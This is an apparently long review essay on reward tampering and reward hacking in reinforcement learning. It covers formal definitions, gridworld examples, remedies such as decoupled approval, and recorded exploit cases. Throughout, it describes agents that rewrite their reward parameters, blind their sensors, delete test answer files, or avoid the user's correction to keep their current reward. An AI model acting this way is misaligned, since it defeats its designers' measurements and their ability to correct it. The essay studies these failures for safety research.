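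The designer expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. Usually these include that the agent does not change the program's code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action. The agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by violating one of the conditions.

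Everitt and colleagues give the example of a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to write itself a higher score. In 2021, they thought most agents were not yet capable of serious tampering. Language models have since rewritten their own reward functions in artificial training set-ups, though in less than 1 percent of held-out trials, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

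Everitt and colleagues draw their model as a causal influence diagram, a graph with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by changing the world:

action A₁ → state S₂ → reward R₂

If the agent's actions can affect the reward parameters, there is a second path:

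action A₁ → parameters Θ₂ → reward R₂

Reward that arrives by the second path is usually worthless to the designer, who cares about the state of the world and not about the parameters. If the second path is missing from the diagram, this proves that the agent has no reason to tamper. But the presence of the path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

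Their running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two of the tiles hold the reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, each of which is either +1 or −1. At each step, the observed reward is

(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

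The diamond parameter starts at −1 and the rock parameter at +1, the reverse of what is intended. Visiting the user's tile sets them to the intended values, and stepping on a parameter's tile flips its sign. The designer's conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the parameter tiles.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Once the objects are in place, the rewards at each step are:

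| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, gathers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, gathers the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both parameters to +1, gathers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will choose the last option, which earns three times the reward of doing what the user wants but leaves the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The second row also counts as tampering, although the agent never changes a parameter, because avoiding a correction breaks the designer's conditions.

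### What an MDP leaves out

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard MDP is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Their definition of tampering depends on the designer's conditions and on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function, and an MDP contains neither.

As a constructed example, suppose a second designer runs a yard with the same layout. The two parameter tiles are switches for machines, one that polishes diamonds and one that crushes rocks into gravel. An object in the goal area earns 1 per step while its machine is on and costs 1 per step in storage while the machine is off. The user's tile is a reset button that turns the diamond machine on and the rock machine off. Every state, action, transition probability and reward is the same as in the original grid, so the yard and the grid are the same MDP.

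In the yard, an agent that turns on both machines and gathers everything has done excellent work, and the 3 per step is real income. In the original grid, the same moves are tampering. The two cases have the same MDP, so a test that uses only the MDP must misjudge one of them. Better data or a more accurate model of the environment wouldn't help, because the agent could know the MDP perfectly and still not know whether its moves were tampering.

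*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the same gap from the learning algorithm's side. A standard algorithm treats whatever feedback it receives, corrupted or not, as the reward of an ordinary MDP. The tampering policy therefore succeeds by the algorithm's objective and fails only by the designer's intent.

The designer could add the intended reward, as in the formal definition of reward hacking. This is enough to show that something is wrong in the original grid, because the observed reward ranks gathering everything above gathering the diamond, while the intended reward ranks them the other way round. But the two rewards would disagree in the same way if the designer had written a bad reward function that rewarded gathering rocks whenever a certain tile was lit. To show that the agent *changed* the reward function,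 the designer must also specify which tiles are the reward function and how they were meant to change.

These additions describe how the environment is supposed to work, so in Zave and Jackson's notation they belong to D, the assumptions about the domain, and not to S, the specification. They are also much less than a full set of intended dynamics. The designer of the grid has to say that the agent won't step on two tiles, but not how rocks slide. Similarly, to call the leaky wall a fault, the designer only has to say what should happen when the robot tries to clip.

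An agent breaks the conditions whether it interferes deliberately or wanders onto a parameter tile while exploring. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on. They measure the difference between the number written to the blocks and the number the agent reads, and compare it with the difference for a baseline agent. They can do this only because they know which blocks hold the reward, since the physics engine treats those blocks like any others.

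### Fooling the reward function

An agent can also corrupt the information that reaches the reward program without changing the program itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

Input tampering is harder to define because the relation between the world and the sensors often changes for innocent reasons, such as when a robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the designer set an *intended range of variation* for the relation between the observations and the features of the world that matter to the task. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relation outside that range.

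The words about features that matter to the task are necessary. If a robot holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole is the same, but its relation to the diamonds has changed. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to the lens. The agent does best by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

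They class input tampering as a kind of *gaming*, which means getting reward from a badly specified reward function without doing the intended task. The program is intact, but it can't distinguish fake diamonds from real ones, so it gives reward for a situation the designer didn't want. Other gaming involves no false information. In CoastRunners, for example, the boat really did hit the targets that earned it reward.

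This classification fits the remedies. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed procedure reliably completes the task, a better reward function can in principle always prevent input tampering. The function would take the whole history of actions and observations as input and give reward only if the agent had followed that procedure. In the grid with fake diamonds, it would reward an agent that moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops. This is no use in practice, since a designer who knows the right moves can program them directly, but it shows that the fault can lie in what the reward function rewards.

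Later papers still refer to the distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) mentions it in its review of related work, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) counts both a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering.

### The dispute over gaming and tampering

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) distinguish two sources of reward hacking, gaming and tampering. In gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. In tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observations, the code or the memory that holds the result. They separate the two because the fixes may differ. A more accurate reward function would stop gaming,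 whereas tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

Skalse and colleagues view tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". They argue that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering, as long as the state records the effects. On this view, an agent that tampers is exploiting a reward function that does not forbid it. They add that an older framework, the corrupt-reward MDP, covers both gaming and tampering.

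Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, introduced that framework. They add a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP, so that in state s the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

where Ṙ is the true reward. For the boat race, C raises the reward in the lagoon. For a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, C turns any true reward into the maximum. For an agent that hijacks its reward channel, C does the same in every state where the hijacking has succeeded.

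The framework covers all these cases because C records only how far the two rewards differ, not why. Everitt and colleagues note that one could define the same thing with two reward functions and no C. The framework is therefore very close to comparing a proxy reward with a true one, and both miss the hole in the wall because the two rewards are identical there.

Skalse and colleagues' argument can be tested on a case where the agent replaces the reward function. In the world with a solid wall, the toy robot now has a third action in Start, "rewire", which overwrites the reward program so that it pays 1 at every later step. Rewiring is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, compared with 0.72 for walking. The designer could try to prevent this by adding a penalty of 10 to the original program for every step in which the program has been altered. The state records the alteration, as the argument requires.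 But the original program no longer runs after the rewiring, so the penalty is never applied and rewiring is still worth 9. Everitt and colleagues also pointed out in 2021 that the original function can't penalize the agent once a new one is in place.

The designer could instead penalise rewiring, while the original program still computes the reward for that step. A penalty of more than 8.28 would make walking the better choice. But if the robot could write in a reward of 1,000 per step instead of 1, rewiring would be worth 9,000 before the penalty. If the robot can write in any number, no fixed penalty is enough.

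The argument therefore holds for a reward function in the mathematical sense, which applies to every state whatever the agent does. The designer's *true* reward is such a function, and it can rank rewiring last. But the argument doesn't hold for a program that the agent can replace. Kumar and colleagues counter that altering a reward function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same numbers. The numbers are the same, so one framework can describe both, but the designer still has to choose between improving the function and protecting it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly counts manipulation of the reward measurement as a subset of reward hacking but says that the two need fundamentally different solutions.

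A gridworld about watering tomatoes falls between the categories. It is one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its tile, and at each step every watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that *look* watered. If the agent walks onto the tile that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, and every plant then looks watered. An agent that stayed there for a whole episode of 100 steps would get the maximum reward throughout, but only about 5 percent of the initially watered plants would still be watered at the end.

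The designers classed this as reward gaming, but described it as a "slightly different form" in which the agent modifies its own observations. It counts as tampering under the 2018 list of things an agent might tamper with, because that list includes the observations. Under the 2021 definitions, it is input tampering and therefore also gaming. The 2021 classification seems best, because the reward program is untouched and the designer could fix the problem by improving that program. This is easy in a simulator, where the program can count the plants that are actually watered. With a camera in a real greenhouse, the designer would have to protect the camera's view of the plants or find another way to measure them.

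"AI Safety Gridworlds" also asks how the agent is supposed to tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once. Either way, the agent goes to a tile and every plant looks watered from then on. Only the sprinkler actually waters the plants, but the agent can't see them with a bucket over its head.

The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues contains a theorem about this difficulty. Suppose the house robot has two hypotheses. In one, the shower is worth 0 per step and baking cakes is worth 1, and in the other these values are reversed. The corruption also differs, so that the robot observes identical rewards under both hypotheses and must behave identically under both. Over ten steps, its two possible true totals therefore add up to 10, so one of them is at most 5. A robot that knew the truth would get 10. By the general theorem, if every true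 reward and every corruption is possible, no policy can get its worst-case shortfall below half of the largest possible shortfall.

To do better, the robot needs to know something about where corruption can happen. One assumption in the 2017 paper is that the designers have made certain states safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab. Here again, the designer has to supply information about the environment.

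### Taking away the reason to tamper

An agent that can tamper with its reward may still have no reason to. The best-known method for achieving this, *current-reward-function optimisation*, changes how the agent scores its plans. A standard agent at step k chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over the coming steps t, so a plan looks better if it changes the later parameters in the agent's favour. The alternative is to maximise

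Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

which scores the whole future with the parameters in force now. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, those are −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A plan to flip the diamond parameter and gather everything then scores 2 − 1 = 1 per step, while gathering only the rocks scores 2, so the agent has no reason to flip anything. *The Veto Variable* (2026) traces the underlying result to a 2016 paper, which found that an agent can modify itself harmlessly if it judges the future by its current goals.

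The method can also make an agent resist correction. An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later behaviour will try to keep its current one. In the grid, it avoids the user because a visit would make it gather diamonds, which its current function scores at −1. It then gathers rocks, which is the wrong task. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it will always follow its current function. This agent leaves the parameter tiles alone, passes the user, receives the correction and gathers the diamond.

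Both versions need the designer to mark which variables make up the reward function. Suppose the designer lists the two parameter tiles as ordinary parts of the state. The reward function is then the whole formula that multiplies objects by tile values, and this formula never changes. Scoring the future with the "current" function therefore makes no difference, and the agent sets both tiles to +1 as before. The method protects whatever the designer has marked, but it cannot work out which variables should be marked.

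Optimising the current reward function also does not remove the robot's incentive to clip through the leaky wall. The reward function is the same before and after the robot clips, so the robot still values clipping at 0.90 in the simulator.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to address input tampering by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent with a bucket over its head could still predict that the tomatoes were drying out, so its reward would fall. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent must also sometimes get observations that reveal how the task is going, because otherwise nothing would keep its beliefs about the tomatoes accurate.

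Uesato and colleagues take a different approach, in which a supervisor rates actions by their overall consequences and the agent prefers actions with higher ratings. The danger is that an action can corrupt its own rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor rates working 1 and pressing a certain button 0, but that pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. A standard agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press the button.

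Their method, *decoupled approval*, has the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy, carry out one, and ask for a rating of the other. If it presses the button with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p when it asks about working and 0 + 10p when it asks about pressing. Working is rated 1 higher on average however often the agent presses, so the agent learns to work. In tests in the REALab simulator, agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did the task well, while standard agents tampered.

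The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering for this to work. But the guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, so it doesn't cover an agent that persuades the supervisor to approve of one particular action. It also assumes that the supervisor understands the environment well enough to judge each action's consequences.

Under that last assumption, a supervisor who believes the leaky wall is solid would rate walking at 0.72 and clipping at 0, whatever happens in the simulator, and the robot would learn to walk. Although these ratings are wrong about the simulator, they bring the dynamics the designer intended into the training, which the reward of 1 for being in Goal could not do.

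## Recorded cases and how researchers sort them

A supervisor can rate walking above clipping only if they know that the designer wanted a solid wall. In real incidents, usually only the researchers who ran the experiment know what they wanted. Researchers have gathered these accounts into two large collections and sorted them into groups. The groupings give some idea of how well people can tell faults in a reward from faults in an environment.

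### Bugs and bad scores in digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score candidate designs with a fitness function and breed new designs from the best ones. The fitness function is roughly equivalent to a reward function, but it usually scores a whole trial at once.

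The collection does keep simulator bugs apart from badly chosen scores. One group, "misspecified fitness functions", holds cases where the score failed to capture what the researcher wanted. Another, "unintended debugging", holds cases where evolution exploited a bug in software or hardware. (The remaining two groups cover solutions that exceeded expectations and resemblances to biology.)

Karl Sims's simulated creatures from 1994 showed both faults. When Sims scored creatures by their average speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid ones that fell over. The fault was in the score, since falling is ordinary physics. When he tried to evolve swimming, the fault was in the simulated physics. Some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the simulator, which divided motion into steps, made errors that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

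The debugging group also includes a case similar to the leaky wall. Players of the video game NERO train robots by placing walls for them to walk around. During the game's development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up and over the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers fixed.

Other cases are harder to sort. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't ruled this out. Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, so the controller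 got a perfect score for gentle braking.

In both projects, faulty physics code gave an absurd design an excellent score. Lehman and colleagues classified the carbon-atom case as misspecified fitness and the aircraft case as debugging. When a score is calculated from simulated physics, an error in the physics is also an error in the score, so it isn't obvious which category applies.

### The 2026 collection

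*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel that shares two authors with the original. Krakovna, a proponent of the broad view, is also an author. It contains 26 cases from many kinds of machine learning, 16 of them newly reported. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well through behaviour the scoring rules allow but the designer didn't want. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. They add that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task.

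The division into reward and environment groups covers only 12 of the 26 cases, six in each group. The other 14 concern superhuman play, large pretrained models and scientific discovery. The reward group includes the CoastRunners case, and the environment group includes an agent that beat a learned model of the game Doom by stopping its monsters from firing. Four cases, all in the environment group, show how well the division works.

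### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents found at least three exploits, each with a different cause. In early versions, the playground had no edge. The hiders, who get a head start, picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalised agents that left it. In the published version, agents lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, while a team wins or loses only 1 point at each step.

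Children playing hide-and-seek know without being told that they mustn't leave the neighbourhood. The designers of a simulated version initially left this rule out of both the reward and the environment, then added it to both. Dharna and colleagues say the case could easily have gone in their reward group, but they put it in the environment group because the designers had changed the environment as well as the reward.

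Box surfing appeared much later, after about 380 million episodes. By then, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area, far from their shelter. The seekers responded by bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is on the ground, and that it can grab the nearest object. If it stands on a box and grabs it, the force moves both.

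The simulator correctly applied the force that the designers had given the agents, so Dharna and colleagues seem wrong to call this a bug in the physics simulator. The designers had chosen an unrealistic rule for movement, since a person standing on a box can't push it along. The ramps that went through walls were different, because there the simulator mishandled the contact between two solid objects.

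It is also unclear whether surfing was a fault. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six stages of strategy, which are the main evidence for their claim that competition produces complex behaviour. But in their discussion, they list it among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. The game continued without a repair because the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

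### StarCraft

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, turned small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II into a test of teamwork. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. By default, the agents receive reward for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning. A simpler option gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

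The benchmark produced one case for each of Dharna and colleagues' groups. In the reward case, the agents fought units whose shields recover when they are not under attack. Instead of killing these units, the agents let the shields recover and shot them down again. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark, explains that the rewards for a battle should total at most 20, but can exceed this because health and shields regenerate.

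The reward increased for every shield point removed but did not decrease when points regenerated. With an equal penalty for regeneration, each cycle of damage and recovery would have earned zero net reward (ignoring discounting). Disabling regeneration would also have fixed the problem, but regenerating shields are part of StarCraft II. The environment was therefore behaving as intended, which is a good reason to attribute the problem to the reward.

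The environment case came from experiments with no reward for intermediate steps. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the team looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had run outside the area where the learning agents controlled them. Control then went back to the game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting.

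The reward matched the benchmark's stated goal of winning as many battles as possible, but it left out the requirement that the learning agents do the winning. The designers had partly enforced this requirement by letting agents order attacks only on enemies within shooting range. This limits their use of a built-in command that makes units advance on distant enemies and attack them automatically. The restrictions had a gap at the edge of the controlled area, where the built-in AI could take over. The researchers closed the gap by changing the boundary logic.

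### The humanoid that moved without its feet

In a standard robotics benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible, and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. Ending the episode early saves computing time and makes learning easier. Otherwise, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would collect penalties for wasted energy, and those penalties would count against the earlier good steps.

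Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see what would happen. Their algorithm searches for many gaits and describes each one by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground, although the researchers had assumed that a share of zero was impossible.

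Dharna and colleagues treat the hip-sliding gait as an exploit and later attribute it to bugs in the physics code. Nothing in their account of the experiment suggests such a bug, and a body can presumably slide on its hips without breaking any laws of physics. The researchers had asked for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, and the algorithm found one they had thought impossible, so it's hard to see what was wrong with the result.

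Lehman and colleagues take this more generous view of an almost identical case in their 2018 collection. A search for fast gaits with every combination of foot contact produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They list it among valid solutions that exceeded expectations. Dharna and colleagues point out the resemblance but don't explain why one robot's behavior counts as a solution and the other's as an exploit.

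The height rule, though, is part of how people convey that they want the humanoid to walk upright, since a reward for forward speed doesn't require it to move on its feet. Ending an episode is formally a transition to a state with no further reward, so the rule belongs to the dynamics, even though a designer could get much the same effect by penalizing a low torso in the reward. This supports the broad view better than any simulator bug does, because the designers deliberately used the dynamics to rule out unwanted behaviour.

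### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell (2002) evolved real circuits on a board of programmable switches, aiming for an oscillator that produced a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. To force an unusual solution, they left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing. The score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness. They sampled the output for 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

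Evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

This case doesn't fit the view that environmental faults are bugs, because real physics has no bug to fix. The researchers wrongly assumed that the circuit was isolated from its surroundings, which Zave and Jackson would class with D, the assumptions about the domain. The score was also faulty. Bird and Layzell themselves observed that it rewarded amplifiers even when the output was only noise.

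The case belongs in both groups because it had two separate faults, not because the boundary between the groups is unclear. Longer samples would have exposed this circuit's fluctuations, but a receiver that picked up a steady outside signal would still have passed. Shielding the board would have blocked the computers' signals, but a circuit could still have scored well with any noise that looked steady for 2 milliseconds. A designer who wanted a stable, self-contained oscillator needed both repairs.

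Lehman and colleagues count one circuit that used unexpected physics as a legitimate solution. The circuit, by Adrian Thompson, had to distinguish two signals of different frequencies. It relied on quirks of one particular chip and on the temperature of the laboratory, and it worked worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. Unlike the radio, it did what its designer had asked, at least in that laboratory.

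### Sorting cases by their repair

Dharna and colleagues put the escaping StarCraft units in the environment group because the researchers changed the boundary logic. They say the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw if the researchers had instead penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over.

This rule is easy to use because engineers know which part of the code they changed, even if they don't remember exactly what they intended. It also helps anyone with a similar problem find out what worked.

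Classifying the problem by its repair is hard to justify because the units ran away before anyone had chosen one. Two teams with identical simulators, rewards and agents could have their problems put in different categories because one team found a penalty easier to program. A diagnosis that depends on the repair also doesn't help an engineer who hasn't yet decided what to change.

Such choices are common because changing the reward can often have the same effect as changing the dynamics, as the penalty of 0.90 for clipping did in the toy example. But the two changes are seldom exactly equivalent. In an invented example, the learning agents win 30 percent of their battles and the built-in AI wins 60 percent. With rewards of 1 and −1, fighting is worth −0.4 and leaving the area is worth 0.2. A penalty of 0.7 makes leaving worth −0.5, so the agents stay and fight. But if they are about to lose,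 staying is worth −1. If the built-in AI has an even chance of winning from there, leaving is worth 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, so the agents still leave. The new boundary logic prevents them from leaving in every situation.

Dharna and colleagues don't apply the rule consistently either. In one of their reward cases, the reward depended on people watching videos of a robot hand and judging whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth. This changed the scene but not the scoring method, so the rule would seem to put the case in the environment group. One could still call it a reward case because the cues made the judgements, and hence the reward, more accurate, but that would sort it by which part was wrong rather than by which part the engineers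 changed.

Another reward case involves Peter Whidden's agent for the game *Pokémon Red*, which earned a reward for each new screen it saw. It stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers, until Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new. The table compares these cases, with untested alternatives in the last column:

| Case | Group | Repair on record | Another possible repair |
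|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away forever | Environment | Outer walls and a penalty | A large enough penalty alone |
| StarCraft units leave the area | Environment | New boundary logic | A penalty for leaving |
| Humanoid slides on its hips | Environment | None | The old height rule, or a charge for a low torso |
| Circuit picks up radio signals | Environment | None | Longer samples and shielding |
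| Robot hand blocks the camera | Reward | Visual cues for depth | A second camera |
| Pokémon agent watches flowers | Reward | Higher threshold for novelty | No animations |

A more stable method is to ask whether the environment behaved as its designers intended. Shields were supposed to regenerate, so shooting them down repeatedly exploits the reward. Units were not supposed to change hands mid-battle, so running away exploits the environment, whichever repair the engineers choose. This method works only if the designers had an intention. Nobody seems to have decided how far hiders should be able to run until some ran too far, so "fuzzy" is a fair description of such cases.

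### Another meaning of "environment"

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort cases by what the model exploits. They distinguish four levels:

- Feature level: surface traits that tend to win approval, such as length or flattery.
- Representation level: shortcuts that score as well as real work, such as invented reasoning that ends in the right answer.
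- Evaluator level: the weaknesses of whatever judges the output.
- Environment level: the tools, logs, tests and observation channels through which the evaluation takes place.

They put reward tampering at the environment level, together with rewriting tests and exploiting camera angles. Tampering does work through the environment's dynamics, but they use "environment" to mean the apparatus that measures the agent's success, whereas Dharna and colleagues use it to mean the world in which the agent acts. The robot hand that blocks the camera is therefore a reward case for Dharna and colleagues and an environment case in the other scheme.

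An older example also falls into different categories under different researchers' definitions. An algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty programs once produced a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. With those files missing, that program and all the others got perfect scores on the test. Lehman and colleagues call this a misspecified fitness function. Wang and colleagues would class it as an environment-level exploit, and it looks like tampering under the 2021 definitions of Everitt and colleagues.

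The leaky wall doesn't fit any of the survey's four levels well, because the robot doesn't fool a judge or interfere with a measurement. This is understandable, since the survey covers language and image models. Like the formal definitions, the survey relies on a gap between the true reward and the proxy, and there is no such gap in the leaky wall case.

### What the collections leave out

Neither collection shows how common these faults are. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe, and they approached researchers who had told them such stories before. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions. They think badly chosen fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise, but they didn't count, and they suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises happen.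 The even split between Dharna and colleagues' two groups is not evidence that the two faults are equally common. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise treat reports of language models exploiting their tests as examples, not as estimates of prevalence.

Choosing cases for their surprise also favours spectacular failures, such as ramps that go through walls. A robot that walks slightly too fast because the simulated floor has too much grip is less interesting to report, but small errors like this may well cause roboticists more trouble.

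The anecdotes are also weak evidence about causes. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that assigning a failure to a type requires evidence of the mechanism, not just the symptom. Most of the anecdotes describe one behaviour and perhaps one repair, without testing factors one at a time. Even a successful repair doesn't identify the fault, as the penalty for clipping showed. In one of Dharna and colleagues' cases, a program that applied forces to two simulated robots learned to push one much harder than the other because it earned more when their scores differed. The researchers never fully established how it told the robots apart.

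The collections also can't include exploits that nobody noticed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers gave an agent the task of finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but when the researchers examined its behaviour, they found that it had never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so that every monster kept changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had never found the trick, so their results did not reveal this flaw in the environment.

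Researchers also leave out many exploits they notice. Lehman and colleagues explain that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, so a bug found and fixed earlier rarely appears in print. Other bugs go unnoticed for decades. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly, raising the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug.

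## Experiments that change the reward or the dynamics one at a time

Researchers can find out what an exploit depended on by repeating the training twice, once with only the dynamics replaced and once with only the reward function replaced. If the exploit disappears in either run, it depended on the part they replaced in that run.

### Why the leaky wall depends on both

Many exploits should disappear in both experiments. The toy example does, as a charge of 0.30 for clipping shows:

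| Dynamics | Reward | Value of walking | Value of clipping | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky wall | Plain | 0.72 | 0.90 | To clip |
| Solid wall | Plain | 0.72 | 0 | To walk |
| Leaky wall | With charge | 0.72 | 0.60 | To walk |
| Solid wall | With charge | 0.72 | −0.30 | To walk |

If the wall lets the robot through with probability q and the reward penalty is c, the robot learns to clip through the wall only if 0.9q − c is more than 0.72. Either a low enough q (a change to the dynamics) or a high enough c (a change to the reward) prevents this. Because the exploit depends on both together, it can't be divided into a share due to the dynamics and a share due to the reward.

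The choice of replacement therefore matters. Almost any exploit will disappear under *some* other reward, such as one for standing still, so the informative replacements are the reward and the dynamics that the designer intended. If the designer wanted exactly the plain reward, substituting the intended reward changes nothing, but substituting the intended dynamics stops the robot from clipping. CoastRunners would presumably give the opposite result. Its makers meant the targets to reappear, so only the intended reward, for finishing the race, would stop the boat from circling. The experiment can locate a fault this way only after someone has stated which reward and which dynamics were intended.

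Researchers can also run an easier version without retraining, scoring the finished policy by the intended reward or in the intended world. This shows that the policy is bad by that standard, but not that training by that standard would have produced a better one. The two best-known older experiments, one on the reward and one on the dynamics, are of this kind.

### Changing the reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the blood glucose of a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents by a true reward. The proxies were wrong in three ways:

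| Kind of error | Example | Number of proxies | Number that led to hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right considerations with the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same concept | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: measuring only part of the domain | Speed near the merge only | 1 | 1 |

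Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, increasing it by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment. In five of the nine settings, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some size, together with a change in behaviour that they call a phase transition. In the epidemic simulator, for example, the proxy left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular.

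The count of five depends on what the researchers varied. They list a Riverraid proxy, which underweights smooth flying, as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

Some of the variations also changed the environment. One made the traffic agent more capable by rounding its chosen accelerations less coarsely. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Rounding affects what happens after the agent chooses an action, so it can count as part of the dynamics. On that reading, a change to the environment made the hacking worse while both reward functions stayed fixed.

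The paper only briefly mentions the case closest to the leaky wall. In Riverraid, a plane flies over a river and earns points for destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. One proxy reward instead favored staying alive and shooting as little as possible. This mostly worked, since larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, so they stayed alive without flying or shooting.

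Fixing the bug would have forced those planes to fly, and rewarding points would have favored flying. Either change would probably have removed the exploit, though Pan and colleagues report neither experiment. Unlike in the toy example, both the reward and the dynamics were wrong, since the proxy was not the true reward and nobody meant the plane to stop in mid-air.

More recent reward functions may be neural networks rather than handwritten code. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged from images whether an agent had assembled a nut. It often reported success too early, and the agent trained on its judgements collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

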